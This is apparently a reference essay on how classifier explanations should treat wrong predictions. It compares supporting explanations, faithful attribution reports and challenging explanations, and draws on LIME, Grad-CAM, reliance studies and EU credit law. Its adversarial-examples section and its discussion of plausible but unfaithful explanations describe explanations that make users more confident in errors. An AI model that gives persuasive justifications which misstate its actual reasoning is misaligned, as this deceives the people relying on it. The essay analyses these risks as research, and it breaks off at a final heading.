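# Explaining a model's wrong predictions: should the explanation support the decision or challenge it?

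## What it means to explain a wrong prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. Most classifiers today learn from labelled examples, and the function they learn usually has too many parts for anyone to follow. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of how to make such predictions understandable to people. Many of its methods attach an explanation to a single prediction, such as a list of words, a highlighted region of an image or a sentence of reasons.

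A classifier that explains its predictions also explains the wrong ones. When it misclassifies an input, the explanation can give reasons for the predicted class, describe what produced the prediction, present the case against it, or give the evidence on each side and let the user decide. Researchers disagree about which of these serves people best, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because they use the word "explanation" for several different things.

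### A score for every class

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, often scaled so that the scores add up to one, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores of the other classes can be explained too.

Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input counted for a class, makes this easy to see. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this kind called LIME. For a photograph, LIME cuts the image into patches, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on every copy, recording the score f for one class. It then fits a simple weighted sum of patches, g, to those scores by minimising

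Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the copies and π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A patch's weight in g is its attribution. Nothing in the procedure refers to the winning class, since whoever runs it decides which score to record. Ribeiro and colleagues ran it three times on one photograph, for which Google's Inception network gave electric guitar 0.32, acoustic guitar 0.24 and Labrador 0.21. The guitar was acoustic. The map for "electric guitar" picked out the fretboard, which goes some way to accounting for the error, and the other two classes got maps of their own.

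*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) can also explain the score for any class c, using a different method. It starts from the last convolutional layer of an image network, a stack of grids that each record where in the image the network has detected one learned pattern. It measures how strongly the score for c responds to each grid, uses the average response as that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. Given a picture of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat when c is "cat" and the dog when c is "dog".

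The maps for different classes sometimes look alike. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows an image for which the evidence maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the class. She objects to demonstrating a method only on the correct class, because a reader then cannot tell that an absurd class would have received the same support.

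### One melanoma, four explanations

In an invented case, a dermatologist photographs a mole that is a melanoma, but a two-class classifier scores it 0.62 benign and 0.38 melanoma. Four things in the photograph affect the benign score: a nearly symmetrical outline, an even brown colour over most of the mole, a blue-black patch at its lower edge, and a coloured sticker the clinic placed on the skin beside it. In the training photographs, such stickers happened to appear mostly next to benign moles. With all four greyed out, the benign score is 0.40. The outline adds 0.12, the colour 0.09 and the sticker 0.13, and the dark patch subtracts 0.12, which gives 0.62.

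Here is what the dermatologist would read under each policy.

- Argue for the decision: "Benign. The outline is nearly symmetrical and the colour is even over most of the mole."
- Report what drove the score: "Benign, 0.62. Towards benign: sticker beside the mole (0.13), outline (0.12), even colour (0.09). Away from benign: dark patch at the lower edge (0.12)."
- Add the case against: "Benign. The outline is nearly symmetrical and the colour is even over most of the mole. However, the blue-black patch at the lower edge is a reason to suspect melanoma."
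- Give the evidence and no verdict: "For benign: nearly symmetrical outline, mostly even colour. For melanoma: blue-black patch at the lower edge."

The first text is a supporting explanation, which gives reasons for the class the model chose. The third contains a challenging explanation, which gives reasons against the chosen class or for another. Here a single calculation can produce both. Because the two scores add up to one, whatever raises "benign" lowers "melanoma" by the same amount, so the attribution for melanoma is the attribution for benign with the signs reversed (0.60 − 0.12 − 0.09 − 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.38). A designer can print only the positive weights to support the prediction or only the negative ones to challenge it. With more than two classes, or with a method like Grad-CAM that discards negative values, finding reasons for another class requires a separate run. Those reasons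 can also come from a different model.

Any policy for explaining wrong predictions also applies to right ones, because the designer has to fix it before the photograph exists. Someone who already knew the diagnosis would find it easy to choose among the four texts, since anyone would want the dermatologist to hear about the dark patch. But suppose the classifier's scores are accurate as frequencies, so that of every 100 moles scored 0.62 benign, 62 are benign and 38 are melanomas. The software will handle all 100 in the same way, and neither it nor the dermatologist can yet tell which are which. If a system could single out its own errors, it would do better to correct them than to challenge them.

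### Convincing reasons and accurate ones

The four texts differ in what they claim to describe. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys what philosophy and psychology have found about explanation. It distinguishes a justification from an account of the decision process. A justification explains why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision was made. For example, "The outline is nearly symmetrical" can justify "benign" even if the classifier never used the outline.

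A justification of an error defends a wrong decision, yet every statement in it may be true. The outline, for example, really is nearly symmetrical. The problem is which facts were selected. Miller notes that people explain to persuade as well as to inform, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. That reasoning assumes the action is right, which nobody yet knows for a new prediction.

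In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a related distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They would treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation always loses something by simplifying the model. They argue that a test of faithfulness must not rely on human opinion about what the right reasons would be, or on the correct labels, since a method should be able to interpret wrong predictions just as well as right ones.

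An explanation of an error can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the invented case is changed so that the sticker alone produced the benign score, and a text generator trained on dermatologists' notes explains the score as "nearly symmetrical outline, even colour". This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it describes nothing the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst one for high-stakes decisions, and give the example of a judge who takes a convincing account of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning. An attribution that identifies the sticker is faithful but quite implausible, which is rather useful when the prediction is wrong, because no dermatologist would base a diagnosis on a sticker.

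In a harder case, the explanation is both accurate and convincing, but the prediction is wrong. Suppose the classifier did go by the outline and the colour, as a dermatologist might, and this melanoma looks like a harmless mole. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) calls plausible explanations of wrong predictions "misleading explanations". It argues that there will always be some, because nothing in the way researchers build explanation methods ties a convincing explanation to a correct prediction. Making explanations more faithful would not eliminate the misleading ones.

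An explanation would help the user if it were more convincing when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* includes a proof that without this difference, a person and a model together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone, since the person accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a made-up system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, although its highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. So neither faithfulness nor a rise in users' accuracy guarantees the other.

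### Accepting and rejecting

Experiments with users usually classify each case only by whether the model was right and whether the user accepted its prediction, which gives four possible outcomes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this set-up to older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it.

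| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance: a benign mole, and the dermatologist accepts "benign" | Underreliance: a benign mole, and the dermatologist treats it as a melanoma |
| Model is wrong | Overreliance: a melanoma, and the dermatologist accepts "benign" | Appropriate reliance: a melanoma, and the dermatologist overrules "benign" |

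Overreliance is accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong answers that users accept. Underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. Appropriate reliance requires both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Neither users' rate of agreement with the model nor their accuracy measures any of these. If a model is right about 90 moles in 100 and a dermatologist accepts every answer, she is correct 90% of the time, but her overreliance is 100%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise point out that a user who always follows an accurate system performs well but is merely complying.

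The terms in the table are not settled. Suppose the dermatologist had already decided on "benign" before she saw the classifier's answer. By the table's older definition, she overrelied. Under a newer definition, used in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the user decides before seeing the advice and overrelies only if she started out right and switched to the model's wrong answer. This definition does not count cases where she and the model agreed from the start, because the model may not have influenced her answer. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 experiments followed the older definition and ten the newer one, so two papers that report "overreliance" may be counting different events. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) uses a third definition, under which a person overrelies by trusting a system that does worse than the person would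 have done unaided.

Overreliance doesn't have to mean carelessness either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the standard example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. A doctor who checks everything and still accepts the wrong diagnosis belongs in the same cell of the table. Two other cases fit the table badly. With more than two classes, a user can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one. And a system that gives evidence without a verdict offers no answer to accept, so its users' decisions need a different scoring method.

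### Who reads the explanation

Developers looking for faults are the only readers who often know that a prediction is wrong, because they work with labelled data. Selvaraju and colleagues collected images that a network had misclassified and drew maps for both the predicted class and the correct class. With these maps, some baffling mistakes seemed justifiable. In another test, they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network classified 82% of a more balanced set of pictures correctly, and the maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. After they added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

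Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed people ten of its predictions. Ten of 27 participants trusted it before they saw explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. The same people answered both times, so part of the change may come from taking a second look. Still, if the purpose is to help people judge whether to trust a model, an explanation succeeds when it exposes a flaw like this one.

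The person affected by the decision uses an explanation differently, to contest the result. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and she points out that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file. A defendant is well placed to spot a wrong entry if the explanation names the entries that affected the score, but a justification written to sound reasonable would not help. Rudin also describes how an unfaithful explanation can mislead a court. Race correlates with age and criminal history, so a rule that cites race could reproduce a model's predictions even though the model never used race. The judge, lawyer and defendant would then all misunderstand the model.

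The person who decides with the model's help, like the dermatologist, is between these two. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose model predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Such a doctor has no label to check the prediction against, but she can learn things the model doesn't have by examining the patient and asking questions, such as how long a mole has looked that way. She needs an explanation that makes her doubt the wrong predictions and leaves her confident in the right ones, and she has to act before anyone can tell her whether the prediction is right.

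## The view that an explanation should argue for the model's decision

A designer has to choose one policy for both right and wrong predictions, and a useful classifier is right in the large majority of cases. The argument for supporting explanations therefore starts with the right predictions. For example, a dermatologist who rejects a correct "benign" prediction may remove a harmless mole, and good reasons for the prediction could stop her.

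Some evidence suggests that reasons have this effect. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. With explanations, people followed 74.6% of the correct advice, up from 69.9%. They correctly overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If a model were right 900 times in 1,000, these rates would mean that people accepted about 42 more right answers and corrected about two fewer wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes, since a missed melanoma does far more harm than an unnecessary operation. The paper also warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Reasons do not always increase acceptance, either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users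 welcomed the explanations but accepted no more of the advice.

A second argument is that people affected by a decision, like Rudin's defendants, can contest it only if they know the reasons for it. If a bank tells an applicant that her income is below its minimum, she can show a payslip if she earns more.

The remaining argument is that a convincing explanation for an incorrect class can help developers understand a model's weakness and write new training examples to fix it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) suggest this in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They also devised a test that gives explanations higher scores for being convincing in this way.

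### Scoring an explanation by the class it suggests

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni worked with convolutional networks that classify text. Such a network compares runs of two to four words with learned patterns, keeps the best match for each pattern, and computes the class scores from those matches. One network classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another classified scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. An explanation consisted of up to three fragments of the text. Fragments that counted for the predicted class were called "evidence", and those that counted against it were called "counter-evidence".

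They set people three tasks, each matching a different purpose of explanation. The first was to find the worse of two models. Participants saw a text that a well-trained network and a poorer one had put in the same class. Each network's evidence was highlighted, and participants chose the more reasonable model. A correct choice earned the explanation method 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not. Wrong choices lost the same amounts, and "no preference" scored zero.

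In the second task, participants saw only the evidence, without the text or the prediction, and guessed the document's class. The network had been more than 90% confident in its prediction. The method earned points when people guessed the class the network had chosen, even if that class was wrong. For example, if the network mistook a physics abstract for mathematics, the method earned full marks when its three fragments led a reader to answer "mathematics" with confidence.

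The third task used predictions with confidence below 70%. Participants saw the predicted class, the probabilities, the evidence and the counter-evidence, and had to work out the true class without reading the text. A method earned points only if participants identified the true class. For example, the model gave one review of kitchen tongs a probability of 0.514 for positive and 0.486 for negative. One method's evidence for "positive" included the words "comfortably in my hand", although the reviewer had written that the handles didn't fit comfortably. The review was positive, so the fragment supported the right class even though it misrepresented what the reviewer had written.

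The study compared nine ways of choosing the fragments:

- Two baselines picked words or short phrases at random.
- LIME scored words instead of image patches.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passed the score backwards through the network and divided it among the words. DeepLIFT did the same with the difference between the score and the score for a blank input. Both came in a word version and a phrase version.
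- Grad-CAM-Text adapted Grad-CAM to phrases.
- The last method trained decision trees to imitate the network's final layers and reported the phrases on which the trees' decisions turned.

For each task and dataset, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 100 texts, half of them misclassified. Three crowdworkers answered each question about the reviews, and 367 took part in all. For the abstracts, 121 graduates and postgraduate students in relevant subjects took part, and one person answered each question. The table shows the average scores for guessing the class, from −1 (worst) to 1 (best).

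| Method | Reviews, model right | Reviews, model wrong | Abstracts, model right | Abstracts, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME (words) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP (words) | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
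| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

LIME scored highest overall, and its fragments suggested the network's class almost as strongly when the network was wrong as when it was right. This is useful to a developer, because a method that works only on correct predictions can't show which words led to an error. A dermatologist would want an explanation more like LRP's phrases on the reviews, which suggested the network's class when the network was right (0.45) but hardly at all when it was wrong (0.08). That drop counts as a failure under the scoring rule. The guessing task also gives little evidence of whether LIME would mislead someone in practice, because participants never saw the document and could not notice what the fragments left out.

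On uncertain predictions, every method scored well when the network was right and badly when it was wrong. On the reviews, LRP's phrases scored 0.60 and −0.43, but random words did about as well, with 0.53 and −0.43, which suggests that people mostly followed the displayed prediction. On the abstracts, LRP's phrases helped people accept right predictions (0.60, against 0.29 for random phrases) but did no better than random phrases on wrong ones (−0.26 against −0.25). People did not always follow the prediction, though. The network gave one computer science abstract 0.48 for physics and only 0.07 for computer science, and LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients". A participant recognised this phrase as computer science and so confidently gave the right answer.

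The task of finding the worse model is the most relevant to developers, and its results were weak. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random fragments. On the abstracts, the phrase versions of LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when both networks were right, but no method stood out when both were wrong. Participants also tended to prefer whichever explanation listed more evidence. Developers have learned from explanations of errors, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their classifier of doctors and nurses, but this study didn't show that developers learn most from the most convincing explanations. It also didn't test whether anyone could use the fragments to repair a network.

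### Reasons that a person can contest

The legal argument for explanations that support the decision is that the people affected need reasons they can dispute, which a technical description of the model may not contain. Górski (2026) applies this argument to credit scoring in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*. He argues that explanation methods serve developers, and that consumers who receive weights or formulas learn nothing they can act on. He calls such disclosure "regulatory fiction", meaning that it complies with the law on paper but doesn't help the consumer.

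Górski proposes "justifiable" AI instead. His idea rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science, much like Miller's, between the context of discovery (how someone reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood, but the written judgment has to set out the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them. It doesn't have to describe what happened in the judge's brain. Górski would ask the same of a bank. He adds that a Polish court that relies on an expert can't justify its ruling merely by saying that the expert decided, and he thinks the same rule should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score.

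Górski's legal basis is the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, significance and effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides a right to explanation, but only where other EU law doesn't already do so, so he concludes that the directive governs credit scoring. He reads the words "significance" and "effects" as requiring more than an account of the algorithm.

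The comparison with a judge has a weak point. A judge's written reasons constrain the outcome, because an appeal court can overturn a verdict if the reasons for it fail. But if a bank writes its justification after the classifier has produced a score, refuting the stated reasons may not change that score. Suppose a model rejects an applicant mainly because she is 55, and the bank's letter cites her income. She can correct the income figure and still be rejected. Górski himself says a technical explanation can give an applicant evidence of age discrimination to use in court, and a letter that mentioned only respectable grounds would hide that evidence.

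A ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limits how far a justification can depart from the actual decision process. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and merely communicating an algorithm isn't enough. This agrees with Górski, but the explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the result given to the customer differs from the actual profiling result, the company must explain how it obtained the actual one. European data protection law thus allows a justification only in addition to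 a faithful account of the process.

Górski does want the two connected. He suggests a language model could write the justification from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. He presents this as future research and warns that such text might only seem convincing.

### Why plausibility makes a poor goal

Someone who wants explanations to support the model's decision will be tempted to choose the method people find most convincing. Many researchers already do something like this. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative test, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion. A common measure of plausibility is the overlap between the region a method highlights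 and the region a person would mark.

The paper examines the usual reasons for this practice one at a time. The first is that plausible explanations are easier to understand. The paper accepts this but points out that implausible ones can be understandable too. Suppose a classifier that tells bees from flies has relied on the flower in the picture. Highlighting the flower may puzzle the user, but adding a caption that names it makes the bad reason clear. An explanation method judged by plausibility would score poorly here, even though it revealed something useful.

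Another reason given for this view is that plausible explanations make a model more transparent. The paper argues that transparency depends on faithfulness. Once the explanation is fixed, knowing how well it matches human reasons gives no further information about how well it matches the model. This is also a reason not to treat human explanations as the correct answers. An explanation method is more like a microscope, and we don't judge a microscope's images by how closely they match what the biologist hoped to see.

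The paper also distinguishes local trust, in a single prediction, from global trust, in the whole system. It grants that plausible explanations raise local trust, and supports this with data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans, first alone and then with a model's answer and a heatmap. They rated how well each heatmap matched their own judgment, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the model and 3.82 when it didn't. The link held after adjustment for case difficulty. But some surgeons had presumably agreed with the model before they saw the heatmap, and may have rated it highly for that reason, so the effect of plausibility on acceptance is less certain than the gap suggests.

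Local trust doesn't simply add up to global trust, the paper argues, because a persuasive explanation of an error can do lasting damage once the user discovers it. A defender of support might answer that if the model is more accurate than its users, making them accept more answers will at least improve their decisions. The paper concedes this too, but shows how little it achieves. If a user accepts every answer with the same probability q, and otherwise decides for herself, then

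team accuracy = q · m + (1 − q) · h

where m is the model's accuracy and h is hers. This is a weighted average, so with a better model the most that persuasion can do is bring her up to the accuracy she would get by handing over the decision.

To do better than the model, a user has to be selective about which answers she accepts, and how selective depends on her accuracy and the model's. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and the user is right 80% of the time regardless of whether the model is. She gives her own answer whenever she rejects the model's. If she accepts 95% of all the model's answers, the team is right 89.5% of the time. If she accepts 95% of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, the team is right 93.1% of the time. To beat the model in this example, she must reject its wrong answers at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects its right ones.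 An explanation that makes every answer more convincing does not create that difference.

The two remaining arguments for plausibility are that it shows a model has learned sensible features and that it signals a good prediction. On the first, the paper distinguishes between changing the model and changing the explanation method. Training a model so that its explanations resemble human ones may well improve it, because it may learn to use better features. Choosing a more plausible explanation method for a fixed model changes none of its predictions, so the errors remain and some of them look better justified. On the second, earlier work by the same researchers on two medical imaging tasks found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions.

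They also compared 16 explanation methods on networks that graded brain tumours. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility was much higher than the probability the network gave to the true class. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. The definition nearly guarantees this, since the networks stayed the same and only plausibility could vary, but the result is still a useful warning to anyone who picks a method by its plausibility score. The five most faithful methods showed the same tendency, but five were too few for a statistical test.

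The paper would still use plausibility to choose between methods, favouring those whose explanations are more plausible when the prediction is right than when it is wrong. LRP's phrases on the Amazon reviews came close to meeting this criterion, but LIME, which did best on the guessing task, did not.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) objects to persuasion itself. It argues that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision process, and don't want to be persuaded of the decision even when it is correct. Convincing them is therefore a different goal from theirs. This objection may be too strict for an applicant who wants a justification from her bank, but it fits the dermatologist better because she still has to decide.

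Convincing explanations don't necessarily make people better at a task either. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) introduced a method that presents a text classifier's features as arguments. People found these explanations much more plausible than the standard ones, but the explanations had no clear advantage when people had to learn from them or use them for real-time assistance. The paper suggests that plausibility may not be necessary for such tasks and would matter more in decision support. But convincing explanations can also do harm in decision support. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

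### Errors that someone causes on purpose

The errors discussed so far have been accidental. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly, usually in a way people don't notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A person who sees the output has some protection, because a wrong label on a familiar object looks odd. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) examines what happens when the person also sees an explanation.

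In the case most relevant here, the altered input produces both a wrong class and an explanation that fits it. Vadillo and colleagues argue that this match can make a person more confident in the error. The attacker can then mislead people with more than the label, because the system also gives reasons for the false answer in the same form that users have learned to expect for true ones.

How much this matters depends on the reader's expertise. Someone with no expertise may accept almost anything. Someone with partial knowledge can check whether the explanation fits the features she recognises, so a deceptive explanation has to match them. An expert will usually notice that the class is wrong, and Vadillo and colleagues think she could be misled only when the input is ambiguous, such as a photograph with two objects in it. These predictions come from a theoretical framework and were not tested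 on users. But they give designers a reason to be careful with explanations that support the model's decision when someone might gain from a wrong answer and users can't judge the answer themselves.

### Advocacy with a label

The best reply to these objections is that arguing for one side can be honest. A defence lawyer doesn't deceive the court by leaving the prosecution's case to the prosecution, because everyone knows whose side she is on and can test what she says. A supporting explanation could meet the same two conditions if it were labelled as the case for the model's answer and the user could check its reasons against the evidence.

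Labelling an explanation with what it is based on would remove one kind of deception. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes judging an explanation's fidelity against the basis it is presented as having. An explanation presented as describing a decision model must match the model, and one presented as drawing on source evidence and domain knowledge must match those. By this standard, "Reasons in favour of 'benign', which may not be the ones the classifier used" can be an honest heading for a list of true facts about a mole. The heading "Why the classifier chose 'benign'" would be false above the same list if the classifier had gone by the sticker.

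Some findings suggest that people do check explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants judged claims with an AI system's help and could compare its explanations with the evidence. One participant reported that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Participants also said they used the explanations less often when the system was wrong (48.1% of the time) than when it was right (55.5%), though this difference is small and self-reported.

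*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* is less encouraging. Eye-tracking showed that when explanations were present, users spent more time looking at them and less time looking at the shift plan. The paper concludes that users took the explanation as reassurance and didn't evaluate it as evidence. If a supporting explanation draws attention away from the material that could refute it, being able to check it may not help users much.

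Checking the stated reasons also can't reveal what the explanation leaves out, such as the dark patch on the mole the dermatologist is examining. In court, an opposing lawyer would bring it up. If the system only gives reasons for its own answer, the dermatologist has to re-examine the mole for anything the explanation didn't mention.

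## The view that an explanation should report how the decision was reached, right or wrong

If the system had reported everything that moved the score, the dermatologist would not have had to search for the dark patch, because the report would have listed it as counting against "benign". The report would also have listed the sticker, which anyone arguing for the prediction would leave out.

On this view, the explainer follows the same procedure for every prediction and doesn't choose facts for their effect on the reader. Supporters expect a faithful account of a bad decision to expose the fault by itself, as a report of the sticker would.

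Bad reasons and wrong answers don't always occur together. A classifier that relies on stickers gives the right answer when the sticker is next to a benign mole, but reporting that reliance is still useful because it warns of future errors. Conversely, when Google's network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this should increase trust in the classifier because the mistake was reasonable. The added trust makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the network, but it could mislead someone who only wants to know what kind of guitar is in the picture.

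### How LIME builds an attribution

LIME fits a weighted sum to the classifier's scores for altered copies of the input, as it did with the guitar photograph. For a text, it makes the copies by deleting words instead of greying out patches. Suppose an invented classifier gives the review "not bad" a score of 0.80 for "positive". Two words allow only four versions, but for longer texts LIME deletes words at random, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation in their tests. In the fit, the weight of a copy z is

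π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. In this example, each deletion halves the weight.

| Copy | Classifier's score for "positive" | Weight of the copy | Score from the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.80 | 1 | 0.71 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| (no words) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

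The best fit starts at 0.144 and adds 0.433 if "not" is present and 0.133 if "bad" is present. LIME would show "not" as counting strongly for "positive" and "bad" as counting slightly for it. For a longer text, it would first select a few words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, and then fit weights for those words alone.

The last column shows how far this explanation can be trusted. The fitted sum is fairly close to the classifier's score for the full review but far off for the empty one. On its own, "bad" lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.10, but after "not" it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80, and a simple sum can't represent both effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a classifier behaves this way even close to the input, there may be no simple sum that explains it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the explanation fits and showing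 the result to the user.

LIME is also limited by how it divides an input into parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no map of patches can explain why, because every patch is sepia. Still, when Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers trained to use at most ten words for any text, its explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. Nobody can run the same test on a large network, because there is no list of what the network uses to check the explanations against.

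### Huskies, wolves and snow

A faithful report can expose a fault that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the test posts right. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

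For their experiment with huskies and wolves, they deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to tell the animals apart by the snow.

The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Eight of the ten predictions they saw were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Before and after seeing LIME's explanations, the students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student's answers mentioned snow or the background.

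In the experiment described earlier, the number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25, even though nobody argued against the classifier. Supporters of faithful reports would hope for this result. But the conditions were favourable, because the classifier had one simple fault, the students knew what a spurious correlation was, and almost half already suspected that the classifier was using snow. The experiment also had no comparison group.

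Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) made the missing comparison in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments, one of which used a similar classifier of huskies and wolves. Over three sessions, participants studied photographs with the model's predictions. Some also saw attribution maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching regions of the photograph but contained no information about the model. After each session, everyone predicted the model's answers on new photographs without maps.

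By the third session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps and 61.4% for the control group. The information in the maps therefore accounted for the higher accuracy, and people without training in machine learning could use it.

### Explaining in order to question

Biecek and Samek (2024) also use the husky picture as an example in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*. They argue that research on explanation has two cultures with incompatible goals. They call these cultures BLUE and RED, partly after the blue teams that defend computer systems and the red teams that attack them to find weaknesses.

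| | BLUE | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible models, legal duties, trust in predictions, ethics | Research on data, exploring models, debugging |
| Reader | Lay users, customers, patients | Developers, researchers, expert users |
| When people read it | Mostly when the model is in use | Mostly during training |
| What makes it good | Simple and easy to understand | Faithful to the model and data, and something the reader can act on |

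Biecek and Samek think that BLUE goals dominate, based on widely cited surveys from 2023, and that RED work needs more attention. They reject the assumption that explanations exist to raise users' trust. They argue that many users don't want to decipher explanations, and that even LIME can be hard to understand without technical knowledge. They also object to scoring an explanation by its overlap with the region an expert would mark, because a mismatch may mean that the model is relying on the wrong region, which a developer would want to know. This objection fits the earlier criticism of plausibility as a goal.

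The word "question" in Biecek and Samek's title refers to people using explanations to question the model. A LIME map of the misclassified husky, for example, marks snow but contains no argument that the animal is a husky. A developer who sees the map asks whether the model has learned anything about wolves, and then tests it. To support this kind of questioning, Biecek and Samek want developers to use several explanation methods together, since each describes only part of a model's behaviour, and to compare models that are equally accurate but work differently. None of this requires the system to produce an argument against a particular answer.

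They say little about the dermatologist. In their example of a model that estimates the risk of dying from Covid-19, doctors are BLUE users, and RED work consists of exploring, testing and repairing the model. They concede that explanations given to lay users can create unfounded trust. So they are mainly arguing for giving faithful reports to developers. The paper is also a position paper, which offers reasons and examples but no new experiment.

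### A report in words

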